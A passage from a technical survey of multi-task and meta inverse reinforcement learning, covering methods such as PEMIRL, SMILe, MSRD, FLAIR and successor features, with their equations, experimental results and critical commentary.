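*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Meta Reward Modeling, which treats each user of a language model as a task. A user's reward is a weighted sum of two base rewards. The inner step adapts the weights to a few of the user's comparisons, and the outer step improves the starting weights and the base rewards, with extra emphasis on users whose choices the model still predicts poorly. On the PRISM dataset of chatbot conversations, the method predicted 64.9% of new users' choices, compared with 64.2% for one reward shared by everyone. With a newer underlying model, it reached 65.2%. Fitting each user's weights without meta-learning gave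 63.1%, which was worse than using the shared reward. The learned starting point therefore prevents most of the harm from fitting a few comparisons, but the gain from personalisation is small. Cai and colleagues tested only how well the rewards predicted users' choices, not whether they led to better replies.

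## Reward models conditioned on an inferred task (from 2019)

MandRIL adapts to a new task by changing the weights of its reward network, which requires solving a planning problem for every gradient step. Another approach keeps the weights fixed and changes an input. An encoder network maps the new demonstration to a latent context, a short list of numbers that identifies the task. One reward network, shared by all tasks, takes this context as an extra input. If each task is to reach a different goal in a maze, the context might represent the goal's coordinates. Inferring a new task's reward takes a single pass through the encoder.

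*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) introduced PEMIRL, which conditions its reward model on an inferred task. It works with continuous states and unknown dynamics. Unlike MandRIL and the method of Gleave and Habryka, it does not need the training demonstrations to be grouped by task.

### The graphical model and the adversarial objective

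PEMIRL assumes that each demonstration arises in two steps. First, a task m comes from an unknown distribution p(m). Then an expert with reward r(s,a,m) follows the soft-optimal policy for that reward and produces a trajectory τ. The dynamics are the same for every task. The learner sees only the trajectories, and trains three networks:

- an encoder q(m|τ), which gives a distribution over contexts for a demonstration
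- a reward f(s,a,m)
- a policy π(a|s,m), which acts in a simulator.

The reward and policy train against each other as in adversarial IRL, with the context added throughout:

D(s,a,m) = exp f(s,a,m) / (exp f(s,a,m) + π(a|s,m))

D is again the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from a demonstration. Since p(m) is unknown, the program gets contexts by picking real demonstrations and encoding them. InfoGAIL instead draws codes from a fixed list, so it has no code for a goal that was absent from training.

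In the experiments, f consists of a reward for the current state plus a shaping term, and both depend on the context.

### Why the networks would ignore the context

As with InfoGAIL's codes, the adversarial objective does not force the networks to use the context m. A reward that ignores m and values Ann's and Ben's paths equally leads to a policy that matches their pooled walks, so the discriminator cannot distinguish the policy's walks from theirs.

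Yu and colleagues therefore also maximise the mutual information between the context and the trajectories that the reward produces. Computing it exactly would require the true posterior p(m|τ). They add a second requirement, that the encoder should match this posterior, and when the two terms have equal weight the posterior cancels out. What remains is the usual matching of demonstrations plus

L_info = E[ log q(m|τ) ]

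where τ is a trajectory generated under context m. Like InfoGAIL's term, it is higher when the encoder can tell from the behaviour which context produced it.

Training the encoder on L_info is simple, because the policy supplies the trajectories. Training the reward is harder, since changing f also changes which trajectories it produces. Yu and colleagues derived the gradient

E[ log q(m|τ) ( ∇f(τ) − E[∇f(τ′)] ) ]

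where f(τ) adds up the reward along a trajectory and τ′ is another trajectory generated under the same context. For example, suppose that under one context the policy goes left 60% of the time, and the encoder gives the correct context a probability of 0.9 after a left turn and 0.2 after a right turn. The gradient is then 0.36 for the reward of going left and −0.36 for going right. The update favours the path that makes the context easier to recognise.

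This could distort the inferred reward, because the demonstrator does not always value the behaviour that identifies a task. InfoGAIL's bonus has a similar problem on shared roads, but there it affects the policy rather than the reward. The adversarial part of the objective works against this distortion, and Yu and colleagues gave L_info a weight of only 0.1.

### Imitating a new task

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on four simulated tasks: moving a point around a barrier to a goal, making a four-legged "ant" walk forwards or backwards, sweeping an object to a target, and pushing a mug with a robot arm. Each task except the ant had 100 training goals and 30 test goals. The ant had only two directions, so its test mainly shows whether the encoder can recognise a familiar one.

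In the first experiment, each method received one demonstration and had to perform the task in the same environment. The table gives average returns (higher is better). "Copying with a context" trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated actions, using an inferred context as input.

| Method | Point maze | Ant | Sweeper | Mug pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, no context | −18.2 | 128 | −152.8 | −51.6 |
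| Copying with a context | −6.7 | 219 | −89.0 | −28.1 |
| InfoGAIL with an encoder | −7.7 | 872 | −87.1 | −27.6 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | 846 | −74.2 | −27.2 |
| Expert | −5.2 | 969 | −50.9 | −23.4 |

Conditioning on the inferred context clearly helps, but inferring a reward adds little. InfoGAIL with an encoder, which learns no usable reward, came close to PEMIRL on three tasks and slightly beat it on the ant task.

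### Re-planning when the dynamics change

The second experiment is a much better test of the reward. After the demonstration, Yu and colleagues either moved the maze's barrier to the other side or disabled and shortened the ant's two front legs, so the demonstrated behaviour no longer worked even though the goal stayed the same. They then used the reward inferred from the demonstration to train a new policy in the changed environment.

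| What the agent used | Maze, barrier moved | Ant, two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the existing policies | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| New policy, adversarial IRL reward | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy, InfoGAIL discriminator as reward | −29.7 | −38.7 |
| New policy, PEMIRL reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

Only PEMIRL's reward led the point around the barrier, and only it made the ant walk in the right direction, though the ant still earned less than half the expert's return. The existing policies, including PEMIRL's own, kept heading for the newly blocked side of the maze. Adversarial IRL without a context had learned an average of the different goals.

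Removing L_info lowered the return in the shifted maze from −14.1 to −39.2, which is worse than reusing an old policy. The full method scored −9.0 in the main comparison, so the results also seem to vary with the training set-up. Changing the number of values in the context had a smaller effect, with returns of −10.6 for one value, −14.1 for three and −15.4 for five.

The theory behind PEMIRL's gradient assumes deterministic dynamics. When Yu and colleagues added random noise to each movement in the shifted maze, PEMIRL scored −17.4, still well above the −30.6 scored by context-conditioned imitation.

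A single demonstration is enough to infer the reward, but training a new policy on that reward took 5.4 million simulated steps in the maze and 18 million for the ant. Training with the true reward took 4 million and 15 million, respectively.

### SMILe and grouped demonstrations

Also in 2019, *SMILe* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel) conditioned a policy and a discriminator on a context, but without a mutual-information term. It makes the context informative by using knowledge of which training demonstrations share a task. The discriminator receives a state-action pair together with other demonstrations of the same task, and classifies the pair as coming from that task's expert or from the policy.

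Suppose the context is one of Ann's walks. Ann always goes left, so a discriminator that uses the context can easily detect a right turn by the policy. The policy must therefore use the context too to avoid detection. The encoder is trained as part of the discriminator, and the policy uses the resulting representation. The encoder can combine several demonstrations, and their order does not matter.

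Ghasemipour and colleagues compared SMILe with a method that copies demonstrated actions and uses the same kind of encoder. In one test, a simulated cheetah had to run at a demonstrated speed between 0.05 and 2.95. With four demonstrations per training task, each keeping only every twentieth step, SMILe missed the target speed by 0.18 on average and the copying method missed by 0.93. Even with 64 complete demonstrations per task, the copying method missed by 0.34.

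Another test required information from more than one demonstration. Each task had a hidden rule that divided lists of four numbers into two classes, and the ant had to walk to one of two places to show which class a list belonged to. After seeing between one and eight demonstrations, SMILe chose correctly 68% of the time. With copying, the ant could walk to either place but chose correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance.

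SMILe also handled changed dynamics, but in a different sense from PEMIRL. Ghasemipour and colleagues varied the physical properties of a two-legged walker, using 50 versions for training and 25 for testing. On a scale where 0 is a policy trained on the standard walker and 1 is an expert trained on each test version, SMILe scored 0.71 and copying scored −0.40. A variant of SMILe given only the expert's states, not its actions, scored 0.74.

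Each demonstration came from the same walker that the policy then had to control, so this tests imitation under unfamiliar dynamics. None of the experiments trained a new policy on a frozen reward. Ghasemipour and colleagues considered matching the expert's states and actions more central to maximum entropy IRL than recovering a reward. Their discriminator is a poor candidate for a reward function, for the same reason as InfoGAIL's.

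### Tasks made of subtasks

One context per demonstration is awkward for a task with stages, such as reaching for a block, grasping it and carrying it to a goal. Yoo and Seo (2022), in *Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a subtask variable c that can change at every step. An encoder infers it from the trajectory so far and the earlier subtasks, without labels. The reward is

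f = r(s,a,c) + γΦ(s′,c′) − Φ(s,c)

The last two terms have the form of reward shaping, with the subtask treated as part of the state. Φ measures "situational empowerment", the most information that the choice of action can give about the next state, given the current state and subtask. If four actions lead to four different states, empowerment is log 4, or 1.39. If an obstacle blocks all movement, empowerment is 0. Yoo and Seo use Φ to separate the reward from the dynamics and to keep the policy from overfitting the demonstrations.

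On simple tasks this made little difference. In simulated hopping, the average return was 3,631, compared with 3,632 for an imitation method with subtasks but no reward. In walking, it was slightly lower than the returns of the other methods with subtasks or empowerment. In a pick-and-place task, it was −3.3, compared with −3.7 for an empowerment method without subtasks and −6.1 for the imitation method. Yoo and Seo report larger advantages on sets of five and ten robot tasks, including transfer to scenarios that were absent from the demonstrations.

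*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines a context for the task with skills shared between tasks, so a skill such as grasping, learned in one task, can help with another. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends PEMIRL's set-up to large populations of agents. Its reward also depends on how the population is distributed over states, so it could describe a driver who avoids crowded roads.

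### Learning without the training environments

PEMIRL has to train its policy on every training task in a simulator. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang object that this is often impractical. For example, someone may have recordings of robots cleaning many differently furnished rooms but be unable to recreate the rooms. The objection matters less when all the tasks share one environment, as PEMIRL assumes, because a single simulator is enough.

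Liu and Zhang's method, MPG, has a few demonstrations of a new task and many of related tasks, but it interacts only with the new task's environment. Its reward has two parts. The first is a discriminator d(τ,s,a), which estimates whether a state-action pair is expert behaviour for the task shown in demonstration τ. Pairs from the same task as τ serve as positive examples, and pairs from other tasks and from the policy serve as negative ones, so MPG can learn from the related tasks using only their demonstrations.

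The discriminator gives little guidance once the agent is far from anything an expert would do. The second part of the reward uses a learned distance p(s) from each state to the nearest expert state. Training pushes p up on the states the policy visits, subject to two constraints:

p(sₜ) ≤ p(sₜ₊₁) + ζ for every observed step, and p(s) = 0 at expert states

If the shortest known route back takes three steps, p can rise no higher than 3ζ. The full reward is

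d(τ,sₜ,aₜ) + λ (p(sₜ) − p(sₜ₊₁))

With the published settings, λ = 100 and ζ = 0.001, each step closer to expert behaviour earns a reward of about 0.1. Without discounting, and with p held fixed, the second part is pure shaping, so it helps the agent return to expert behaviour but does not change which behaviour is best.

Liu and Zhang tested MPG on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven robot tasks such as opening a drawer. MPG had 2 to 25 demonstrations of each target task and 200 of each related task. Object positions and other details varied between attempts. MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the average for whichever of nine other methods did best on each task. It had the highest average on eight of the nine tasks, though its lead on door locking, 57.6% to 52.0%, was well within the uncertainty.

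PEMIRL averaged only 11.0%, even though it could practise in all the training environments. Liu and Zhang attribute this to how much training meta-learning needs, since every method had a fixed amount. PEMIRL was also at a disadvantage because the other methods started from a policy that copied the target demonstrations. The comparison shows that meta-training is an inefficient way to learn one task, but it is little evidence of how well PEMIRL infers rewards with enough practice.

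In ablations, combining MPG's discriminator and distance rewards worked better than using either alone. Without demonstrations of related tasks, MPG did about as well in most environments as with the distance reward alone, so the discriminator helps mainly when those demonstrations are available. Adding the distance reward to GAIL, without related tasks, helped in three of five environments.

MPG's reward changes along with its policy throughout training, and Liu and Zhang say the reward cannot be reused to train a new policy from scratch. So although MPG addresses the objection about training environments, it lacks the re-planning that was PEMIRL's main advantage.

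### Separate encoders for goals and dynamics

A context that mixes the goal with the demonstrator's way of moving may fail when they occur in a new combination. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) addresses this with separate encoders for dynamics, such as which of a robot's legs work, and goals, such as walking forwards. Suppose the training data show a cheetah running forwards with only its front leg working, and walking forwards with only its back leg working. The new task is to walk forwards using only the front leg.

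Unlike PEMIRL, ConTraIRL does not infer the task. It receives labels for the dynamics d, the goal g and the phase ψ, which is one of 20 stages in the movement. A contrastive loss gives two expert states similar dynamics vectors if they share dynamics and phase, even when their goals differ. The goal encoder trains in the corresponding way. A second loss separates expert states from those of the policy. The reward for a state is

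Φ_d(s,d)·z_d(ψ) + Φ_g(s,g)·z_g(ψ)

where Φ_d and Φ_g are the two encoders, and z_d and z_g are their average outputs for expert states with the same dynamics or goal in that phase. For the front-legged walk, z_d can come from the front-legged run and z_g from the back-legged walk.

On new combinations in four simulated robots, ConTraIRL's policies achieved between 93% and 97% of the expert's return, compared with between 88% and 92% for the best alternative, a contrastive method that does not separate the two factors. Replacing ConTraIRL's two encoders with one reduced its result to between 27% and 59% on the three robots tested. Separate encoders are therefore important to ConTraIRL, but other designs can do nearly as well without them. ConTraIRL's advantage was larger in simulated care tasks, such as feeding a person while avoiding a pillar, where it succeeded 62% of the time and the best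 alternative 31%.

The separation was incomplete. A small network could read the goal from the dynamics vector 44% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

ConTraIRL also needs expert states from the new combination, and its main results use a fifth of the states in one target demonstration. In the cheetah test, return fell from 95% of the expert's to 53% with a tenth of the states, 27% with a twentieth and 4% with none. Gui and colleagues also train the reward and policy together in the target environment, whereas PEMIRL's re-planning test uses a reward inferred before the environment changes. The dynamics part of ConTraIRL's reward describes how experts with a given body move, so the reward partly models their behaviour as well as what they want.

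### When a context adds nothing

All these experiments used simulated tasks that the researchers knew to be different. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) tested PEMIRL on 3,186 real voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They treated each vessel as a task and gave the encoder three voyages by each of the 41 test vessels, none of which appeared in the training data.

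PEMIRL predicted the ships' moves better than a linear reward shared by all ships. But PEMIRL's reward is also a neural network, which could explain the improvement, so Vaidheeswaran and colleagues added a control with the same network and training budget but no context. The table also includes two other versions. The first column gives the typical probability assigned to a ship's actual move, calculated from the reported log-likelihoods. The second shows how often a new policy, trained from scratch on the frozen reward, reached its destination.

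| Reward | Probability of actual move | Destinations reached |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, linear | 17% | 18% |
| Shared, neural | 23% | 59% |
| Neural with vessel context (PEMIRL) | 20% | 59% |
| Shared, standard adversarial IRL | 24% | 81% |
| Original PEMIRL program | 28% | 35% |

In the matched comparison, adding the context made predictions worse and did not help the new policies. The network did use the context, since changing it alone altered the reward 60% as much as changing the whole state and action. But the context mostly repeated vessel characteristics that the reward already received as inputs. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues removed those inputs, the shared reward still predicted better than the one with context.

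The original PEMIRL program complicates this result because its reward predicted moves better than any other in the table, although its success in training new policies varied greatly between runs. There was no matching version of the program without a context, so the comparison cannot show how much the context contributed.

The reward also received each ship's destination as an input, so the context had only differences between vessels left to explain. In PEMIRL's own experiments, the context usually had to identify the destination. Vessels differed little in the shapes of their routes. Their speeds varied much more, but most of that variation disappeared when Vaidheeswaran and colleagues compared voyages on the same route. Their model chose only a ship's direction, so the study does not show whether a context would help predict speed.

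## Splitting a shared goal from personal style (from 2020)

People who share a goal often pursue it in different ways. Two table-tennis players may both want to land the ball on the far side of the table, one with topspin and the other with a slice. As with Ann and Ben, learning one reward for both players would blend their strokes, while learning a separate reward for each would make no use of what they share. With separate rewards, the learner can also mistake a player's style for part of the goal, as happened with the two elbow positions in Reacher.

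According to *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), learning a separate reward for each user is highly unstable when users label only a few stretches of robot behaviour. Its method trains one encoder on all users' recordings, then fits a small reward network to each cluster of users.

### A task reward and a strategy reward

Chen, Paleja and colleagues divided the reward itself, in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020). Their method, multi-strategy reward distillation (MSRD), gives strategy i the reward

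Rᵢ(s) = R_task(s) + aᵢ Sᵢ(s)

R_task is a network that all the strategies share, Sᵢ is a network for strategy i alone, and aᵢ is the weight given to that strategy. Every demonstration helps train R_task, whatever its strategy.

The demonstrations alone cannot determine this split. Adding any function F(s) to R_task and subtracting F(s)/aᵢ from each Sᵢ leaves every total Rᵢ unchanged. For example, R_task could be zero, with each strategy reward containing a full copy of the goal. This problem is in addition to the shaping ambiguity, and it would remain even if the learner knew every Rᵢ exactly.

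MSRD therefore penalises the strategy rewards. It trains the networks as in adversarial IRL (AIRL), by minimising

−E_demo[log D] − E_policy[log(1 − D)] + α E_policy[‖Sᵢ(s)‖]

where D is the AIRL discriminator built from Rᵢ. The last term makes it cheaper to put common content in R_task, where it is free, than to repeat it in each Sᵢ.

Suppose three strategies visit a state equally often, all with aᵢ = 1, and their total rewards there are 9, 11 and 16. If the penalty squares the strategy rewards, it is minimized when the task reward is the average, 12, which leaves −3, −1 and 4 for the strategies. The published formula does not square them, so the penalty on a single number is its absolute value, and the task reward that minimizes the total is the median, 11. The squared version resembles Gleave and Habryka's penalty on distance from the mean, but it compares rewards instead of network parameters,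 which avoids the difficulty they had with neural networks.

R_task captures what the demonstrators have in common, which may include more than the task. If they all play right-handed, R_task can reward playing right-handed. The penalty also counts only the states that each strategy's policy visits. If only the slicing policy holds the racket low, the learner can move the reward for a low racket into R_task and cancel it in the topspin reward without increasing the penalty, because the topspin policy never holds the racket low.

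MSRD needs a strategy label for every demonstration and must train on all of them together. Later methods have different requirements. *DROID* distils both a reward and a policy from recorded data, for settings such as surgery where trial and error is not feasible. *Learning from Diverse Experts* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) infers a list of rewards for each expert, one per objective, and penalises disagreement between the experts' lists. The experts then differ mainly in how they weigh the objectives, and a second network predicts those preferences for unlabelled demonstrations.

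### Explaining a newcomer with known strategies

FLAIR, which Chen and a partly new group published in 2022 in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, needs no strategy labels and takes demonstrations one at a time. For each new one it does the following:

1. Try to imitate the demonstration with a mixture of the policies it already has. In each state, every policy j proposes an action aⱼ, and the robot performs the weighted average Σ wⱼaⱼ. The weights are non-negative and sum to one.
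2. Try up to 2,000 random sets of weights in a simulator, and measure how far the states that each mixture visits are from the demonstrated ones, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions.
3. If the best mixture's divergence is below a threshold, accept the mixture.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy and strategy reward on the demonstration with AIRL. Keep them as a new strategy if the new policy comes closer than the mixture did.
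5. Update the task reward, the strategy rewards and the policies.

Tanwani and Billard had already matched new experts with combinations of known policies in *Transfer in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Strategies*, but they attributed each way of doing the task to a different reward. ELIRL mixes reward components, whereas FLAIR mixes actions. If one policy steers left around a tree and another steers right, the average of their actions may hit the tree. Step 3 should reject such a mixture because its path would not match anyone's demonstration. An unusual demonstrator then gets a new strategy, whereas a shared prior would pull that person's reward towards the average.

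The update in step 5 uses the MSRD loss and a new one, between-class discrimination, which compares demonstrations with each other. Let Sⱼ(τ) be the discounted total of strategy reward j along demonstration τ, and let τⱼ be the "pure" demonstration for which FLAIR created strategy j. If demonstration i has weight wᵢⱼ on that strategy, training pushes the rewards towards

exp Sⱼ(τᵢ) = wᵢⱼ exp Sⱼ(τⱼ)

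by minimising the squared difference between the two sides. A stroke that is one quarter topspin should therefore have a total topspin reward about 1.4 lower than pure topspin, since log 4 is 1.39. A stroke with no topspin should have as low a topspin reward as possible. This rule rests on an assumption: wᵢⱼ measures a policy's share of an averaged action, and nothing guarantees that it is also a ratio of probabilities under the strategy reward.

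### Simulated demonstrators

Chen and colleagues tested FLAIR on balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk. Each task had ten demonstrations from an algorithm that trains an agent to perform the task in varied ways. FLAIR represented each set of ten with an average of 6.3 strategies for the pendulum, 5.3 for the lander and 3.3 for the walker.

The table shows the average return of the learned policies and the correlation between learned and true task rewards over 10,000 test trajectories. AIRL's returns come from training on each demonstration separately, while its correlations come from training on all ten together. The pendulum correlations for AIRL and MSRD are derived from the published test statistics.

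| Task | Return: AIRL | Return: MSRD | Return: FLAIR | Correlation: AIRL | Correlation: MSRD | Correlation: FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −173 | −166 | −39 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Lander | −7,418 | −9,895 | −6,347 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Walker | −30,637 | −74,166 | −7,064 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

MSRD's task reward was more accurate than AIRL's in all three tasks, which supports separating the goal from the style. FLAIR's task reward was more accurate than MSRD's, clearly in the walker task and slightly in the other two, even though MSRD had the true strategy labels. FLAIR's returns are less impressive. A successful landing earns 100 points, so its average return of −6,347 on the landing task suggests that many landings failed, and its lead over AIRL on that task was not statistically significant.

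Without its new between-class discrimination loss, FLAIR's pendulum return fell from −39 to −130, but the task reward it learned was just as accurate. The loss therefore seems to help FLAIR learn the styles but not infer the goal.

Using mixtures also reduced training: FLAIR needed 77% fewer simulated episodes than AIRL to model a demonstration equally well. In a longer test with 100 demonstrations per task, it created 17 strategies for the pendulum, 10 for the lander and 6 for the walker. Chen and colleagues considered this concise, but they had generated 95 of each task's demonstrations by mixing the five policies that produced the other five, so five strategies could in principle have been enough. The task reward also became somewhat less accurate as demonstrations accumulated. The researchers attributed this to forgetting, because AIRL's rewards keep changing during training. The order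 in which demonstrations arrive also matters, because FLAIR does not reinterpret old ones when it adds a strategy.

### Table tennis with 28 people

The test with people used a robot arm with seven joints and a table-tennis racket. One student taught it a push, a slice, a topspin stroke and a lob by moving the arm by hand. Then 28 other students learned the four strokes, practised, and recorded five repeats of the stroke they preferred.

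Chen and colleagues made 20 mixtures of the four policies. For each participant, they picked the mixtures closest to and furthest from the recorded strokes. They also trained a third policy from scratch on that person's strokes, limited to 20 practice episodes on the robot. The participants returned and watched twelve strokes in random order, four from each policy. After each stroke, they used a five-point scale to rate four statements about whether the robot did the task and six about whether it followed their style. The table gives average totals, with standard deviations in brackets.

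| Policy | Task score (16–80) | Style score (24–120) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest mixture | 66.9 (10.3) | 96.6 (17.4) |
| Furthest mixture | 59.5 (12.8) | 70.3 (23.7) |
| Trained from scratch | 56.6 (12.3) | 90.0 (18.0) |

The three policies differed significantly on both the task and style scores (p < 0.001). The effect sizes below are in standard deviations of the participants' differences, calculated by dividing each paired t statistic by the square root of 28. The closest mixture outperformed training from scratch by 0.96 on the task (t = 5.06, p < 0.001) and 0.36 on style (t = 1.93, p = 0.032). It outperformed the furthest mixture by 0.54 on the task (t = 2.88, p = 0.004) and 1.11 on style (t = 5.88, p < 0.001).

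The style result against training from scratch is fragile. The reported p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The difference of 6.6 points is just over a quarter of a point per rating. The large gap between the two mixtures is better evidence that FLAIR's measure of closeness identifies strokes that people recognise as their own.

The advantage on the task score may have little to do with personalisation. Several participants called the strokes trained from scratch "jerky" or "noisy", while the mixtures combined four policies the researchers had trained until they worked smoothly. The participants had also just learned those four strokes, so their favourite strokes probably resembled those four.

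The robot's policies came from copying demonstrated movements and correcting drift, so the study did not test the learned rewards. With 20 episodes per person, AIRL produced no meaningful policy on the robot. The ratings support mixing known strokes to suit a new player, but the evidence for splitting the reward comes from the simulations.

### A reward that all tasks share

A household robot has the opposite problem, with many tasks and one proper way of behaving. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, argue that it is fairly easy to write a reward for throwing out the rubbish or mopping the floor. It is much harder to list everything the robot should respect along the way, such as handling delicate objects with care and closing cupboard doors. They call this second part the common-sense reward, and write the reward for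 task t as

r_t(s,a,s′) = r̄_t(s,a,s′) + f(s,a,s′)

The reward for each task is r̄_t + f, where the task part r̄_t is known and f is the same for every task. Each task has its own policy and its own AIRL discriminator, which uses this reward, so all the discriminators train the same f. Because r̄_t is fixed, the learner cannot shift reward from one term to the other, which is possible in MSRD.

Glazer and colleagues asked whether a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward would behave like the experts. Successful imitation does not show that it would, because a reward that changed along with the policy during training, as MPG's did, may not guide a new agent.

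The experiments used simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and two simple, invented common-sense rules: move the hand at a set speed, or keep the total size of the motor commands at a set level. With 60,000 demonstrations of one task and one target position, the agent trained during IRL learned the rule, but a new agent trained on the resulting reward did not, even with the same task and target. For the speed rule, the correlation between the learned and the true common-sense reward was only 0.18.

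More varied demonstrations solved the problem. The table shows how close new agents came to the set speed and command size. "One task" means five target positions of the same task, and the ranges cover five such tasks.

| Source of the common-sense reward | New agent's task | Speed, % of set value | Command size, % of set value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | Same task, new target | 82–93 | 90–92 |
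| One task | Different task | 20–50 | 43–63 |
| Six tasks, five targets each | Unseen task | 86 | 92 |
| None, task reward only | Unseen task | 40 | 52 |

When agents learned a new task using a reward learned from one other task, they did roughly as well as an agent with no common-sense reward. A reward learned from six tasks did transfer to a task it had never covered. Agents trained with it completed that task at least 98.9% of the time, and the correlation with the true reward was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for command size. More data cannot explain the improvement from one target to five, because the five targets had fewer demonstrations in total (50,000) than the single target.

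Variety in the tasks probably helps by removing coincidences. If every demonstration follows the same path, a reward for being at certain points on that path distinguishes experts from novices just as well as a reward for moving at the right speed. Across six tasks, the right speed stays the same while the path changes.

Even with demonstrations of the new task, a multi-task version of AIRL without the split completed it only 64% to 68% of the time and followed both rules less closely than an agent with no common-sense reward. The experiments had favourable conditions, however, because the task rewards were exactly right and both rules concerned the robot's own movement and applied at every moment. A rule about cupboard doors, by contrast, matters only occasionally and depends on recognising a cupboard.

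### Shared rules and personal preferences

Some shared expectations are absolute. A kitchen robot should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, infer such constraints by looking for behaviour that would have earned a high reward but that the experts avoided. Constraints learned from one task tend to forbid everything the expert did not do, but demonstrations of other tasks show that much of this behaviour is allowed.

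Even a constraint inferred this way may depend on the demonstrator's body or vehicle. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved that under idealised conditions the learner recovers every state from which failure is inevitable, not just the failures themselves. A safe driver never enters either set, so the learner cannot distinguish them by observing safe driving. Suppose a car is heading for a tree at 20 metres per second and cannot steer, only brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop, so the learner forbids that speed anywhere within 40 metres of the tree. A car with brakes twice as strong needs only 20 metres, so this rule would make it too cautious, while a rule learned from the stronger car would let the weaker one crash.

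*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) combines shared constraints with personal rewards. The method groups unlabelled demonstrations with EM and fits a linear reward to each group. It then tries forbidding states that no demonstration visits, and keeps each ban that raises the likelihood of all the demonstrations by more than a threshold.

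In a small gridworld with ten demonstrations from a walker who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, the method correctly identified the forbidden water squares and the two preferences. It also marked as forbidden some harmless squares that neither walker had visited, because banning unused routes makes the demonstrations more probable. If there are four equally good routes and the demonstrators happen to use only three, banning the fourth raises the probability of each demonstration from 1/4 to 1/3. This increases its log-likelihood by 0.29, well above the threshold of 0.05 that Shah and colleagues used in one of their tests.

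In that test, they ran the method with one group and with two on 50 sets of demonstrations. With two groups, it found 95.5% of the forbidden squares, up from 93.5% with one, and the mean squared error of the inferred constraints fell from 0.027 to 0.023. Two earlier methods, which assume a single known reward, had errors of 0.25 and 0.36. Separating the walkers' preferences therefore probably doesn't account for most of the improvement over them.

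## Rewards built from a basis shared by many agents (from 2021)

MSRD splits each reward into a shared part and a personal part. This suits table-tennis players with a common goal better than commuters, who may weigh speed, cost and crowding differently. Each commuter's reward can instead be a weighted sum of the same few components, as in ELIRL. ELIRL needed known features and dynamics, and solved a full planning problem for every task. From 2021, researchers learned the components from many agents' behaviour or from practice on other tasks, and looked for ways to avoid repeated planning.

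### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, separated what a policy does from how much it is worth. For a linear reward, written here as w·φ(s,a), the successor features of a policy π are the discounted feature totals it can expect after taking action a in state s:

ψ(s,a) = E[ φ(s₀,a₀) + γφ(s₁,a₁) + γ²φ(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a

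The policy's value is then a dot product, Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)·w, where ψ(s,a) holds the feature totals that Abbeel and Ng matched, stored separately for each starting state and action. The same policy can therefore be evaluated under different weights without new planning. For example, a policy that will collect three red fruits and one orange fruit is worth 7 to someone who values red at 2 and orange at 1, and 5 to someone who values red at 1 and orange at 2.

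The totals are specific to one policy, but new weights usually require a different one. Barreto and colleagues therefore store successor features for several policies. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest ψ(s,a)·w under any stored policy. If the stored features are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as each of them, though it may not be the best possible.

### Learning the features from other agents

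*PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) used this representation to infer rewards from demonstrations by several agents with different goals in one environment. The learner is given the identity of the agent that produced each demonstration, but not the agents' rewards or the features that make up those rewards.

Each agent k has its own weights wₖ and successor features ψₖ, while all agents share φ. The learner alternates between two steps:

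1. Adjust ψₖ and wₖ so that a softmax of ψₖ(s,a)·wₖ predicts agent k's recorded actions.
2. Adjust φ and ψₖ so that φ(s,a) equals ψₖ(s,a) − γψₖ(s′,a′), where s′ and a′ are the next recorded state and action.

With one agent and one feature, ψ is the Q-value and φ is the reward. If Q is 5 now and the discounted Q at the next step is 4.5, the reward is 0.5. Filos and colleagues call this inverse temporal difference learning because it reverses the usual method, which computes successor features from a known φ. It works on recorded data alone, but they prove that it does not resolve the shaping ambiguity.

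New agents trained on the inferred rewards achieved 92% of the return of agents trained on the true rewards on a simulated roundabout, 77% in a grid of coloured coins and 35% in FruitBot, a game played from images. Agents that copied the demonstrated actions achieved 81%, 69% and 37%. Inferring a reward therefore helped in the two simpler environments but not in FruitBot. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

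The full PsiPhi-Learning algorithm also trains an agent on its own rewards, using the same φ. In the coin grid, this agent faced four new tasks, each a different combination of liking and disliking two colours. It reached the maximum score on each task after one episode, while an imitation method needed 100. The agent received rewards during that episode and found its new weights by regression, so the test does not show that it could infer those weights from one demonstration.

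Each demonstrator has a separate ψₖ, so the computation required grows in proportion to the number of demonstrators. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) later applied successor features to IRL without a discriminator.

### Learning the features by practising

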